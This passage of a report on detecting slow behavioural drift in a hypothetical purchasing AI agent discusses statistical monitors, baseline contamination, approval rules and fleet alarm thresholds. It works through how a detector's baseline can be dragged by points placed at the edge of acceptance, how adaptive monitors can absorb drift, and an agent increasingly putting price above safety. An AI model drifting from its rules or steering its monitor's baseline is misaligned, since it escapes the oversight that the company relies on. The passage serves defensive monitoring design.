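| | EWMA | 155 or 205 | 343 or 344 |
| Large shifts, frequent | Shewhart | 371 | 370 or 371 |
| | CUSUM | 178 or 219 | 344 |
| | EWMA | 23 or 44 | 342 or 343 |

In cells with two numbers, the first is for charts that began with 5 samples and the second is for charts that began with 200. Small shifts were half a standard deviation of a single measurement, and large shifts were three standard deviations.

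The EWMA did worst under heavy contamination because it averages over many samples, so it flags each large shift a little late and lets a few bad samples into the baseline. The Shewhart chart flags a shift of that size immediately, so its baseline stays clean. It loses this advantage with small shifts, because it rarely flags them and lets nearly all the bad data in. Slow drift resembles these small shifts, at least at first.

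A baseline that has absorbed bad data delays the detection of real drift and also causes more false alarms. Suppose the purchasing agent's baseline has crept up to 21% while the acceptable rate is still 20%. If the agent rises to 22%, it is only half a standard deviation above the baseline, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 38 days to detect the change, instead of 10 with a baseline of 20%. An agent that stays at 20% is now half a standard deviation below the baseline, so the companion chart for falls gives a false alarm every 38 days instead of every 940.

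Huberts and colleagues tested a heavily contaminated scenario with five starting samples. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) caught 70% of bad samples while the baseline was updating, compared with 82% when the operator could clean the baseline. The share of good samples that triggered a false alarm rose from 0.15% to 0.74%.

After a year of absorbed drift, the purchasing agent's baseline is 26.9%. If someone then restates the safety rule and the agent immediately returns to 20%, the chart for falls raises an alarm on the second day. This would be the company's first clear alarm, even though the agent would be behaving as intended.

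Huberts and colleagues recommend updating the baseline as long as the operator can explain each alarm and trace the problem to its start. Their shifts were all sudden, and the advice is sensible for a machine that breaks on a particular day, but slow drift has no obvious start. An operator who removes only the last two weeks of data after an alarm may leave months of drift in the baseline.

Some charts need no calibration period. A self-starting CUSUM compares each new observation with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then adds it to the baseline. This suits a new agent, but the early baseline rests on few observations, so a change can easily become part of it. In Bourazas (2024), *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, such charts gave a false alarm every 370 observations on average. When the mean rose by half a standard deviation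 after only 10 observations, a self-starting CUSUM with an allowance (k) of 0.25 took an average of 289 observations to detect the change, not much below the 370 between false alarms. When the same rise came after 100 observations without a change, detection took 46. Bourazas also warns that a larger allowance speeds up the detection of big changes but increases the risk of absorbing small ones.

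For the purchasing agent, a shift of half a standard deviation is a rise from 20% to 21%. A company that relies on a self-starting chart from the first week has little protection against a change of this size until the agent has worked for several months.

### Dragging a baseline on purpose

So far, we have assumed that the agent drifts without regard for the monitor. Computer security researchers have studied the worst case, in which someone feeds a detector data chosen to move its baseline as fast as possible. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated this maximum speed for a simple detector. The detector stores the mean of n past observations, accepts anything within a distance r of that mean, and updates the mean with each new observation.

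The attacker's best move is always to place each new point exactly at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction the attacker wants the mean to go. The effect depends on the detector's memory.

If the detector remembers everything, the first hostile point is one of n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. Measured in multiples of r, the displacement after i hostile points is

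1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Each point has less influence than the last, so the attacker's work grows exponentially with the distance.

If the detector instead keeps n fixed, each new point has a weight of 1/n however long the attack has lasted. Every hostile point moves the mean by r/n, and after i of them the displacement is simply

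i/n.

If the baseline starts with 1,000 points, moving its mean by three radii takes about 19,000 hostile points when the detector keeps every point, but only 3,000 when the baseline's size is fixed. Kloft and Laskov call the second result "surprisingly pessimistic". That result is exact if each update replaces the old mean with a weighted average, and holds on average if the detector discards a random old point. Discarding the old point most similar to the new one does not help either. They tested this last rule on real web traffic with a baseline of 250 requests and 20 types of attack, and no attack needed more hostile requests than 35% of the baseline's size.

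The fixed-n detector with the weighted average is equivalent to the purchasing company's moving baseline, with u = 1/n. The bound is also equivalent to the speed limit, since the baseline can move each day by at most u times the largest gap that the test tolerates. Suppose the company uses u = 0.05 and raises an alarm only when a day's rate is three standard deviations above the baseline. If we ignore noise, an agent that deliberately stayed just inside that limit could raise the baseline by 0.3 percentage points a day, or 6 points in 20 days. An agent that drifts through habit or a cluttered memory isn't trying to stay near the limit and will usually move much more slowly.

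Kloft and Laskov then derived a more reassuring result for an attacker who controls only a fraction v of the data. Let D be the current displacement in radii. A hostile point arrives with probability v and pushes the mean forward by 1/n. An honest point arrives with probability 1 − v and, on average, pulls the mean back towards its starting position by D/n. The two effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected displacement can never exceed

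D = v / (1 − v).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only about a twentieth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. To move it by three radii, the attacker would need to control at least three quarters of the traffic.

This ceiling does not protect a company that monitors an agent against a baseline of the agent's own decisions. The ceiling exists because honest data from others keep pulling the baseline back, and this baseline contains none. The fraction v is therefore 1, the formula has no finite value, and the displacement grows without limit as i/n, whether or not the agent intends to move the baseline. If human buyers made half of the decisions in the record, v would be one half and the ceiling would be one radius, but that protection would fail if the buyers began to copy the agent.

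Kloft and Laskov also analyse a detector that returns to a safe earlier state once it rejects too much honest traffic. This tightly limits how far an attacker can move the baseline, but this method, too, needs a supply of data that the attacker does not control.

### When gradual poisoning fails

Gradual poisoning can have more difficulty shifting the baseline of a more complex detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested such attacks on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress normal data and reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error signals unusual data. The detectors monitored a small water treatment plant built for research and regularly retrained on new readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings, for example to report a low water level until a tank overflowed.

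Four of the ten attacks succeeded, and only after the researchers had reduced their size. Three of these failed once the detector also monitored two related sensors. The fourth needed no poisoning, because the alarm threshold was too high to catch it, and it failed when the researchers lowered the threshold. Kravchik and Shabtai attribute the detectors' resistance mainly to physics. The water level in a tank depends on the flow into and out of it, so a false level reading conflicts with the other sensors' readings.

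A monitor of the purchasing agent would probably offer less resistance, for three reasons. No physical law ties the agent's choice between price and safety to the number of safety records it opens, so a change in its habits could shift both together. The water plant detectors also kept their old training data while they learned from new readings, much like a baseline with full memory. Most importantly, the attacker had to make the detector accept the attack while it still accepted normal operation. A drifting agent doesn't have to meet the second condition, because it has stopped behaving in the old way and nobody will notice if the monitor would now reject that behaviour.

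### Adaptive monitors for AI agents

Several published monitors for AI agents use moving baselines or adaptive thresholds, and their developers present this as an advantage. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes a monitor that adapts twice. It first standardises each measurement using the mean and standard deviation of a rolling window of 80 observations. It then combines the results into scores for areas such as safety and efficiency, and compares each score with a reference that moves a quarter of the way towards the new score at every step.

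This arrangement can hide a steady drift completely. Suppose the purchasing company entered one price-first rate a day. The rolling window is on average about 40 days old, so the first step turns the agent's steady drift into a constant score of about 0.4. The moving reference in the second step then catches up with this score, and the difference between them falls to zero. The monitor's joint test of all the scores misses the drift too, because it compares them with their own running mean, which also catches up. Only a change in the speed of the drift would show up in these tests.

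Shukla's experiments do not test for this. In simulated workflows with injected faults, the monitor detected "goal drift" in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, and its false-positive rate was 0.9% instead of 4.5%. The 6.7-second improvement for goal drift does not fit the paper's range of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds for all types of fault. In a separate test of gradual change, the delay was 22% shorter than with the moving reference alone, but Shukla does not state how fast the change was or how long it lasted. The real data were 8,400 events from two weeks of an office assistant's work, and the purchasing agent's rate rises by only 0.28 points over the same length of time.

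Adaptive thresholds may well allow a faster response to faults that develop within seconds, which is useful. But this isn't evidence that they help with drift that takes months, which the same adaptation makes harder to detect.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework from the bank Barclays that keeps a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues. It has a stricter rule for changing baselines and adopts a new one only when the agent declares a new goal and behaves consistently with it. If each baseline stayed fixed as long as the goal did, the purchasing agent's drift would remain visible, because its goal never changes. But the framework also uses sliding windows and thresholds that adapt to past variation, and the paper does not specify how much of the comparison moves with them.

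Wang and colleagues consider gradual change, giving the example of a trading agent that adopts slightly more aggressive strategies over time until the risks add up. However, their evaluation has no category for gradual drift. It used 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model, of which 362 were harmless and most of the rest were attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and unauthorised access. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, but the paper reports no separate result for the drift detector. Language models also produced the monitoring logs and scored them, so the figure is weak evidence of how the framework would perform on a real agent.

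Richard and colleagues nevertheless list both designs among promising ways to detect drift in military agents, and cite Shukla's finding that adaptive monitoring is faster than static thresholds. Before relying on either monitor to detect slow drift, a company or an army would need to test it on an agent that changes by a few hundredths of a standard deviation a day for at least several months.

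## Updating the baseline without losing the original standard

A fixed baseline keeps drift visible, but it also makes the monitor flag every change the company has approved. The company therefore has to update the baseline, and needs a rule for when the agent's recent behaviour can become the new standard. The obvious rule is to accept a new version of the agent if it is about as good as the last accepted one, but small losses can then add up over successive versions. Drug trials often follow a similar rule, and statisticians call this problem biocreep.

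### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment could be worse than the standard one by more than an agreed margin. A treatment that passes may become the standard in the next trial. Losses that are each within the margin can then add up over several trials, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated how often each trial would pass a treatment that was worse than the standard. If 69% of new treatments are worse, a treatment that passes the median trial still has a 56% chance of being worse. The 69% is an assumption, so the result is evidence that the margins give weak protection against decline, not that medicine has declined.

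Software is much easier to change than a drug, so the problem could be worse there. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this when the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether to let companies update diagnostic software without a new review each time. They simulated software with two measures of quality: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared several approval policies, with 50 runs of each simulation:

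| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, early improvement and then swings |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Nothing (approve all updates) | omitted | 0.711 |
| (No updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |

In the steady-decline case, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the two measures alternating. Each step was acceptable on its own, but every two steps lowered both measures by 0.0125. Comparing each proposal only with the last approved version led to about nine approvals and left the software 0.073 less sensitive than the original, well outside the margin. Comparing each proposal with every approved version led to about one approval before updates stopped.

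Comparison with the first version alone also worked there, but it did badly when the software improved first. In that simulation, proposals got better for 15 time points, then alternated between ten of decline and ten of improvement. The original software was so poor that most later versions beat it, so the policy approved about 42 updates, many of them much worse than versions already in use. At its worst, it averaged 6.3 bad approvals within a window of 15 time points, counting an approval as bad if the update was unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The last-version policy did well this time, presumably because it requires a new version to be better on one measure, and a version that is worse on both fails that requirement.

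Comparing each candidate with every approved version means running many tests, and each test can go wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore test against the oldest version first and stop at the first failure. They also set an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each new test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test leaves the window. With an infinitely long window, no part of the budget would become available again, and the policy could approve very little.

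This protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was 0.04 better on both measures than the version in use, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 with the all-versions policy, 0.771 with the last-version policy and 0.790 with no checks at all. That seems an acceptable trade-off where safety matters.

The all-versions policy failed when changing conditions kept reversing the ranking of the versions. Bad updates looked good at particular moments, and final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) later proposed a policy that learns from incoming results how readily to approve updates and can decline to make a prediction, at a fixed penalty. If conditions change by only a limited amount at each step, the average loss stays below this penalty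 plus a chosen margin. The purchasing agent could similarly decline to decide on an order and pass it to a human buyer. But the method needs new cases with known right answers at every step, and many choices between price and safety have no agreed right answer.

The 2019 simulations show that bio-creep can happen even when every update passes its check. Their steady decline was designed to provoke bio-creep, so they don't show how common it is.

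### Twelve updates of the purchasing agent

Suppose the company updates its baseline every month. The agent makes 12,000 relevant decisions in that time, and the company accepts the new baseline if it can be 95% confident that the price-first rate has risen by less than 2 percentage points. It uses paired replay, so an older copy of the agent decides the same orders. If the two versions' choices have a correlation of 0.7, the difference has a standard error of

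√(2 × 0.3 × 0.16 / 12,000) = 0.0028,

or 0.28 points. The agent passes if the measured difference is below about 1.5 points, because 1.645 standard errors must still fit under the margin.

The agent drifts by 0.6 points a month. Its chances of passing are:

| Month | Rise since last month | Chance of passing | Rise since the anchor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | over 99% | 0.6 points | over 99% |
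| 2 | 0.6 points | over 99% | 1.2 points | about 88% |
| 3 | 0.6 points | over 99% | 1.8 points | about 17% |
| 4 | 0.6 points | over 99% | 2.4 points | about 0.1% |
| 12 | 0.6 points | over 99% | 7.2 points | practically none |

The agent has about a 98% chance of passing all twelve month-on-month checks. By the twelfth check, it puts price first in 27.2% of conflicts, and the company has a year of reports showing no unacceptable change. The agent usually fails in the third month if it is compared with the anchor instead.

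More data would not improve the month-on-month check. If the company compared separate samples instead of pairs, the standard error would be 0.52 points, and the drifting agent would fail about one check in seven by chance. Pairing removes most of that random variation, so the agent passes more reliably, because 0.6 is less than 2.

Checking only against the anchor has the weakness that Feng and colleagues found. Suppose the company tightens the safety rule in March, the rate falls to 15%, and managers approve the new behaviour. If the agent later drifts back up to 21%, it passes because it is only one point above the original 20%, even though it has moved six points from the March version. The company should therefore keep every approved version as well as the anchor. If it tracks a single rate, it only has to replay the versions with the lowest and highest approved rates each month, since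 an agent within 2 points of both is within 2 points of all the others.

The all-versions rule also blocks changes that the company wants. If managers relax a rule the agent follows and the rate rises to 24%, every later version will fail the comparison with the original. The company then has to record the change it approved and adjust the comparison by that amount.

### A procedure for updating

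An update could go as follows:

1. Store the anchor where the agent and the updating software cannot change it. It should include the original decisions, a frozen copy of the agent with its memory, the safety rule as it then stood, and the date.
2. Take the data for the new baseline from a period that ended some time ago.
3. Ask people to review a random sample from that period before admitting any of it.
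4. Compare the current agent with the approved versions and the anchor on the same orders.
5. Send the update to a manager if the baseline would move further from the anchor than a fixed limit.
6. Log the decision, the reasons for it and the measured effect.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, advises tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials, which is similar to keeping the anchor. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids bio-creep by testing all the candidate lengths of a treatment in one trial, much as the company can give all its versions the same orders. But an anchor becomes less relevant as the work changes, and its alarms then take more effort to interpret.

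The time gap gives the company a chance to catch drift before it enters the baseline. The best single CUSUM setting for this agent takes about 53 days on average to detect the drift against a fixed baseline, so a 90-day gap leaves roughly five weeks to investigate. Drift a tenth as fast takes about 200 days to detect, so the gap is too short. A 90-day gap also leaves the baseline out of date for three months after every approved change, unless the company enters the change by hand.

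Reviewing data before adding it to the baseline is better than adding everything that raised no alarm, which Huberts and colleagues showed lets small shifts through. But reviewers may also miss slow drift. After one month, the agent puts price first in about 2,470 decisions, only 72 of which are due to drift. A random sample of 100 of these decisions would include about three caused by drift, and each may look reasonable on its own. Reviewers should check how often the agent puts price first overall, as well as individual decisions.

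Whoever updates the baseline should also accept or reject whole periods of data. If they remove 100 unjustified exceptions from a month with a 20% exception rate and keep everything else, the baseline falls to 19.3%. An agent whose behavior hasn't changed will then look 0.7 percentage points worse than its own record.

Even partial contamination weakens a comparison. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Crossover makes the two groups more alike. Drifted decisions in the purchasing agent's baseline likewise make the baseline more like the agent's current behavior.

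After a confirmed alarm, the company should remove the affected data from the baseline, back to the estimated start of the drift. When drift is slow, the last day the CUSUM was at zero is often too late a cutoff, and the day the agent passed the 2-point tolerance is later still. At 0.02 points a day, the agent reaches the tolerance on day 100, and the 100 days before it have an average rate of 21%. It is safer to go back to the last period that people reviewed independently, even though this may leave a short, noisy baseline for a while.

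A limit on total movement protects the company when all the other checks fail. With A as the anchor's rate, M as the proposed baseline and c as the limit, the company allows the update only if

|M − A| ≤ c.

The moving baseline that closes 5% of the gap every day reaches the limit after about 120 days of drift with c = 2 points, and after about 70 days with c = 1 point. Reaching the limit should count as an alarm. If the software only held the baseline at 22%, the CUSUM with k = 0.5 would take about another 60 days to signal, ignoring noise. The size of the limit is a policy choice, but the limit offers no protection if managers raise it whenever it is inconvenient.

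### Testing whether a change is large enough to matter

Most of the tests described so far look for any change at all. A long-running agent will almost certainly change a little, so with enough data such a test will eventually raise an alarm. Tests for "relevant" change instead compare the distance from a benchmark with a tolerance Δ. No alarm is due as long as

|μ<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>| ≤ Δ at every time t,

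where μ<sub>0</sub> is the mean in the benchmark period and μ<sub>t</sub> is the mean at time t. For the purchasing agent, μ<sub>0</sub> is 20% and Δ could be 2 points.

Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, developed a version for data that arrive continuously. It searches for jumps in the mean, averages the observations since the latest jump, and calculates

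√N × (n/k) × (|recent mean − benchmark mean| − Δ).

Here N is the number of observations in the benchmark, n the number since the latest jump and k the total number so far. The alarm goes off when the result passes a threshold that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, typically to 5%. The threshold also accounts for error in the benchmark mean, which a simple comparison with 22% would ignore.

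Researchers tried the new test on glucose readings from a man with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pump kept his levels safe. They used 100 overnight readings as the benchmark. Four standard tests all raised an alarm within the next 39 readings, before any reading had left the normal range. The new test, with a tolerance of 4 millimoles per litre, never raised an alarm.

The method also gives a running estimate of how far the mean has moved, which is the largest Δ that the data rule out. In German opinion polls, this estimate was about 0.75 percentage points for the Christian Democrats until March 2021, when it jumped to about 2 and then rose to almost 4. The standard tests had already detected a change and stopped within the first 24 polls after monitoring began. A company could report this estimate for its agent every month, since "the agent has moved by at least 1.3 points" is more useful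 to a manager than "the agent has changed".

Bastian and colleagues assume that the mean moves in jumps, but slow drift is gradual. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) allows for gradual change. Its test compares the benchmark with averages over windows of many lengths, so it can detect both short, large departures and long, small ones. An earlier test, proposed in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs, 2020), needed a smoother curve and more data. In one simulation with 200 observations, the new test detected a clear breach of the tolerance in 87% of runs and the earlier one in 0.2%.

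The new method also estimates when the drift exceeded the tolerance. For July minimum temperatures in Melbourne, with the years up to 1950 as the benchmark, it puts a 1-degree departure in 1972 and a 1.5-degree departure in 1990. These dates are approximate. In a simulation where the true date lay 77% of the way through the record, the average estimate fell between 69% and 81%, depending on the amount of data and the type of noise. The test is designed to run once on a complete record, so a company that repeated it every month would get more false alarms than intended.

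A relevant-change test works well for deciding whether to accept an update, but poorly as an early warning. The purchasing agent does not pass a 2-point tolerance until day 100, weeks after an ordinary CUSUM would probably have signalled. The company can use the CUSUM to decide when to investigate and the relevant-change test to decide whether the baseline may move.

### What ship motors can teach

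Engineers face a similar conflict when they monitor machines whose normal behaviour changes. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, studied 45 electric motors on 15 ships. Their monitor predicts each motor's temperature from its power, speed and other readings, then checks whether the motor is hotter than predicted. On several ships, maintenance had changed the cooling, and one motor afterwards ran about 7 degrees below the prediction. A monitor that isn't adjusted for such a change can miss a fault, because the motor has to warm by about 7 degrees just to reach the predicted temperature.

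A fault-detection study corrected its predictions with an adjustment based on recent errors. One version reset the adjustment only when a test found a lasting shift, while the other updated it continuously with a moving average. Both left out the latest four hours of data. In the one real fault analysed, about two hours passed between the start of overheating and failure, so the adjustment could not absorb a fault of that kind before the failure occurred.

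To test the method, they added 1,000 simulated faults to real data. They also reversed the direction of the real temperature shifts to see what would happen if motors ran hotter than predicted:

| Change in normal temperature | Monitor | False alarms | Missed faults | Typical warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter | No adjustment | 189 | 58 | 49 minutes |
| | Continuous adjustment | 4 | 95 | 42 minutes |
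| | Fixed limit of 130°C | 1 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Cooler | No adjustment | 4 | 68 | 48 minutes |
| | Continuous adjustment | 4 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| | Fixed limit of 130°C | 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |

When motors ran hotter, the adjustment eliminated nearly all the false alarms but made the monitor miss more faults. The fixed limit missed none but gave much less warning. Tveten and Stakkeland suggest using the adjusted monitor for early warning alongside a fixed limit, and mention that engineers could also cap the adjustment. The purchasing company can copy this arrangement, using the anchor as its fixed limit.

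A monitor for the purchasing agent can't copy the four-hour delay so easily. The temperature method uses duration to separate faults, which develop within hours, from harmless changes in cooling, which last for more than a day. In the purchasing agent, the dangerous change is slow, so this kind of adjustment would treat months of value drift as a new baseline and remove it from the measurements.

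### Recording what the company approved

The company needs another way to separate approved changes from drift. The most direct is to measure the effect of each approved change when it happens. Suppose managers relax the safety rule for office furniture on 1 May. By then the agent's rate has drifted from 20% to 21.2%. Under the new rule, it is 24.2%.

If the company makes 24.2% the new baseline, it also approves the 1.2 points of drift. Instead, it should run the versions of the agent from just before and just after the change on the same orders. The figure is 3 points higher for the later version, and the entire rise is in office furniture. The company adds those 3 points to the original 20% and expects 23% from now on, so the other 1.2 points still show up as drift.

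The comparison also reveals side effects. If the price-first rate had also risen for brake parts, the managers would not have authorised that increase. Similarly, someone who approves a new model because it is faster has not approved everything it does differently, so the company should explicitly decide whether it accepts the new rate.

The errors in these adjustments accumulate. If each paired comparison has a standard error of 0.28 points, the sum of twelve has a standard error of about 1 point, half the company's margin. It is therefore still necessary to compare the current agent directly with the anchor from time to time, on orders that none of the approved changes affected.

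### A written rule as the baseline

A written standard has an advantage over any record of behaviour because it doesn't change when the agent does, but people revise written standards too. For example, Anthropic has revised the constitution it uses in training its Claude models, which describes the values and behaviour it intends them to have. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. According to Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026), the old version was a list of principles, while the new one is meant to teach the model how to think. Anthropic calls it a "living document", according to Storyboard18.

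*Claude's Constitution*, on Anthropic's current web page, calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as it describes, and that some specialised models do not fully fit the text. The constitution can therefore serve as a standard for judging behaviour, but it can't replace a measurement of how a model behaved in January. Because the web page can change, anyone who uses the constitution as an anchor should save the dated text that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published on 21 January 2026 (*Claude's Constitution*).

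The purchasing company should judge old and new decisions by both versions of its rule whenever it revises the text. Suppose a revision in May allows more exceptions for urgent orders, and reviewers find these shares of unjustified exceptions:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| January's decisions | 10% | 6% |
| June's decisions | 18% | 10% |

If the company judges each month by the rule then in force, it sees 10% both times and concludes that nothing has changed. Applying the new rule to both months shows that the share rose from 6% to 10%. The looser wording hid the agent's growing tendency to make exceptions without good reason.

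If managers revise a written standard to match what the agent already does, or ask the agent to draft the revision, drift in the agent's behaviour can become official policy. Several Claude models contributed to Anthropic's constitution, so that text is not wholly independent of the systems it describes. This does not make the constitution wrong, but people should be able to explain why a revision is desirable without pointing to the agent's current behaviour.

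### Retiring an anchor

Sooner or later, some of the tasks in the anchor will no longer exist. If the company stops buying brake parts, it can still replay old brake orders as probes. But if it also replaces the purchasing software and the old orders no longer run, it has to remove them from the anchor.

The company should prepare the new anchor while the old and new tasks overlap. It compares the agent with the old anchor one last time, then has people review the agent's choices on the new tasks and measures the behaviour they accept. If the agent fails the final comparison, the company should resolve that failure before setting the new anchor. It should retire only the obsolete part of the old anchor, so if it stops buying brakes, it keeps the record for steel.

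For an entirely new product line, there may be no approved behaviour to compare with. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* makes a similar point about medicine, where showing that a new treatment is no worse than another means little without good evidence for the other. Two versions of the agent that make the same choices about an unfamiliar product may both be wrong, so the company has to review those choices directly before using them as a standard.

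The old anchor belongs in an archive, with the date and reason for its retirement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is such an archive for the company's safety goals. One entry preserves the wording of an internal security testing goal that Anthropic set on 19 February 2026, and records that the company completed it on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. With a similar archive, an auditor could check whether the purchasing company retired a standard because the tasks it covered had ended or because the agent had begun to fail it.

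### Error, correction or learning

Suppose the comparison with the anchor shows a reliable rise from 20% to 22%. The rise could have three explanations, which no test on the rate can distinguish. It is an error if the agent's notes exaggerate the savings. It is a correction if the agent previously rejected safe suppliers because it misread their certificates. It is a legitimate use of experience if the agent has learned that some cheaper suppliers have passed new inspections.

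Someone has to read the decisions, check the facts behind them and decide which kind of rise the company will accept. That person should not be the manager whose budget benefits from lower prices. Feng and colleagues warn of a similar conflict of interest among manufacturers, some of whom have changed products partly because competitors find it hard to compare themselves with a moving benchmark.

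They also doubt that a fully automatic policy can approve good updates quickly and control errors indefinitely. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. That would be too rare for the purchasing agent if the automatic checks missed its drift, because 0.6 points a month adds up to 14.4 points in two years. To keep undetected drift below 2 points, the company would need a review about every three months.

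## Setting alarms, testing the monitor and tracing the cause

People can review a single purchasing agent every three months, but a company that runs 200 of them has to use alarms to choose which agents people review first. A threshold that suits a single chart produces far too many alarms across the fleet.

### Thresholds for 2,000 charts

Suppose the company follows ten signals for each agent, which makes 2,000 charts. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm every 938 days on average, so 2,000 of them together raise about two a day. Investigators who have to check two false alarms a day will soon stop looking carefully.

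To limit false alarms to one a month across the fleet, each of the 2,000 charts must average 60,000 days, or 164 years, between false alarms. Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold of about 9.1 for this. The chart then takes about 19 days to detect a sudden rise of one standard deviation, instead of 10. The higher threshold delays detection of slow drift proportionally less, because the drift adds more evidence each day than the day before. Ignoring noise, the drift of 0.02 points a day triggers an alarm after 93 days instead of 82.

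A threshold this high is more vulnerable to wrong assumptions. If one day's rate has a correlation of 0.2 with the next and the company ignores this, the interval between false alarms on each chart falls from 60,000 days to roughly 3,500, and the fleet raises a false alarm about every two days. A fleet makes the error easy to notice, because 2,000 charts of sound agents should raise about 12 false alarms a year. If the company runs the charts on a year of behaviour that people have already reviewed and gets 200, the threshold is too low.

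English hospitals have used an even larger set of charts since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes risk-adjusted CUSUM charts for deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, which makes about 16,500 charts in all. Each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, compared with 0.6% for the purchasing company's charts. The system generated 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013, and Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could explain 49 of them, or 19%. Staff check every alert before it goes to the hospital, and hold back repeats within nine months and alerts based on fewer than five expected deaths. They sent 203 alerts in this period.

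### Pooling the agents or ranking them

The company could instead average all 200 agents' rates in one chart. If every agent drifts by 0.01 standard deviations a day, perhaps because they share a model, averaging cuts the noise by a factor of 14 without reducing the drift. Ignoring noise, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then signals after 12 days. If only one agent drifts, the average moves so little that the same chart takes more than two years to signal.

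Li found this weakness in a monitor of answer quality. When quality declined mildly on only one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same budget.

Pooling also assumes that daily noise is uncorrelated between agents. A correlation of only 0.05, which a discount from a shared supplier could easily cause, multiplies the variance of the average by 11.

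Some methods fall between one pooled chart and 2,000 separate ones. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) compared six procedures on 100 simulated streams, keeping the total evidence for the change constant but spreading it over 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams. Procedures that discount weak evidence from individual streams were fastest when the change was in a single stream, while one designed for many faint shifts improved as the change spread. The company doesn't know in advance how many agents will drift, so it makes sense to keep one pooled chart per signal alongside the individual charts.

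Ranking helps when people's time is limited, because the company can sort the charts by their totals and run its paired replays on the agents at the top. Halme and Koivunen describe a similar rule for sensors, which also adds a small constant to each unobserved sensor's total at every step so that the monitor can't stay with the same few sensors for long. But a ranking has a top twenty even when all 200 agents are sound, so the company can't tell from it how many of the twenty need attention.

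### Limiting the share of false alarms

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported changes that are false. It is a natural target for a fleet of agents, because investigating one false alarm among twenty real ones wastes little time.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no agent ever changes, such a procedure will still eventually raise an alarm, and that alarm will be false. They therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time, a measure they call "error over patience".

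Their procedure gives each chart an e-detector, the running evidence from bets against the baseline. With K charts, it reports the r charts with the most evidence if each of them has at least

K / (αr),

choosing the largest r for which this holds. The more charts rise together, the less evidence each one needs. Suppose the company updates 2,000 detectors once a day and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% in any report it makes within a year. It sets α = 0.1/365. A chart that rises alone needs evidence of 7.3 million, but if twenty rise together, 365,000 is enough for each.

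That standard is demanding because when no agent has changed, every report is entirely false, so the 10% limit allows at most a 10% chance of even one false alarm in the whole year. A CUSUM at the threshold of 9.1 has evidence of only about 9,300.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their procedure with simpler ones on 100 simulated streams, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101. They measured delay as the mean number of observations until 80% of the changed streams were on the list at the same time.

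| Rule | Runs with a false alarm by observation 400, no change | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no allowance for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| One stricter threshold for every chart | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Threshold that falls as more charts rise | 3% | 85 | 77 |

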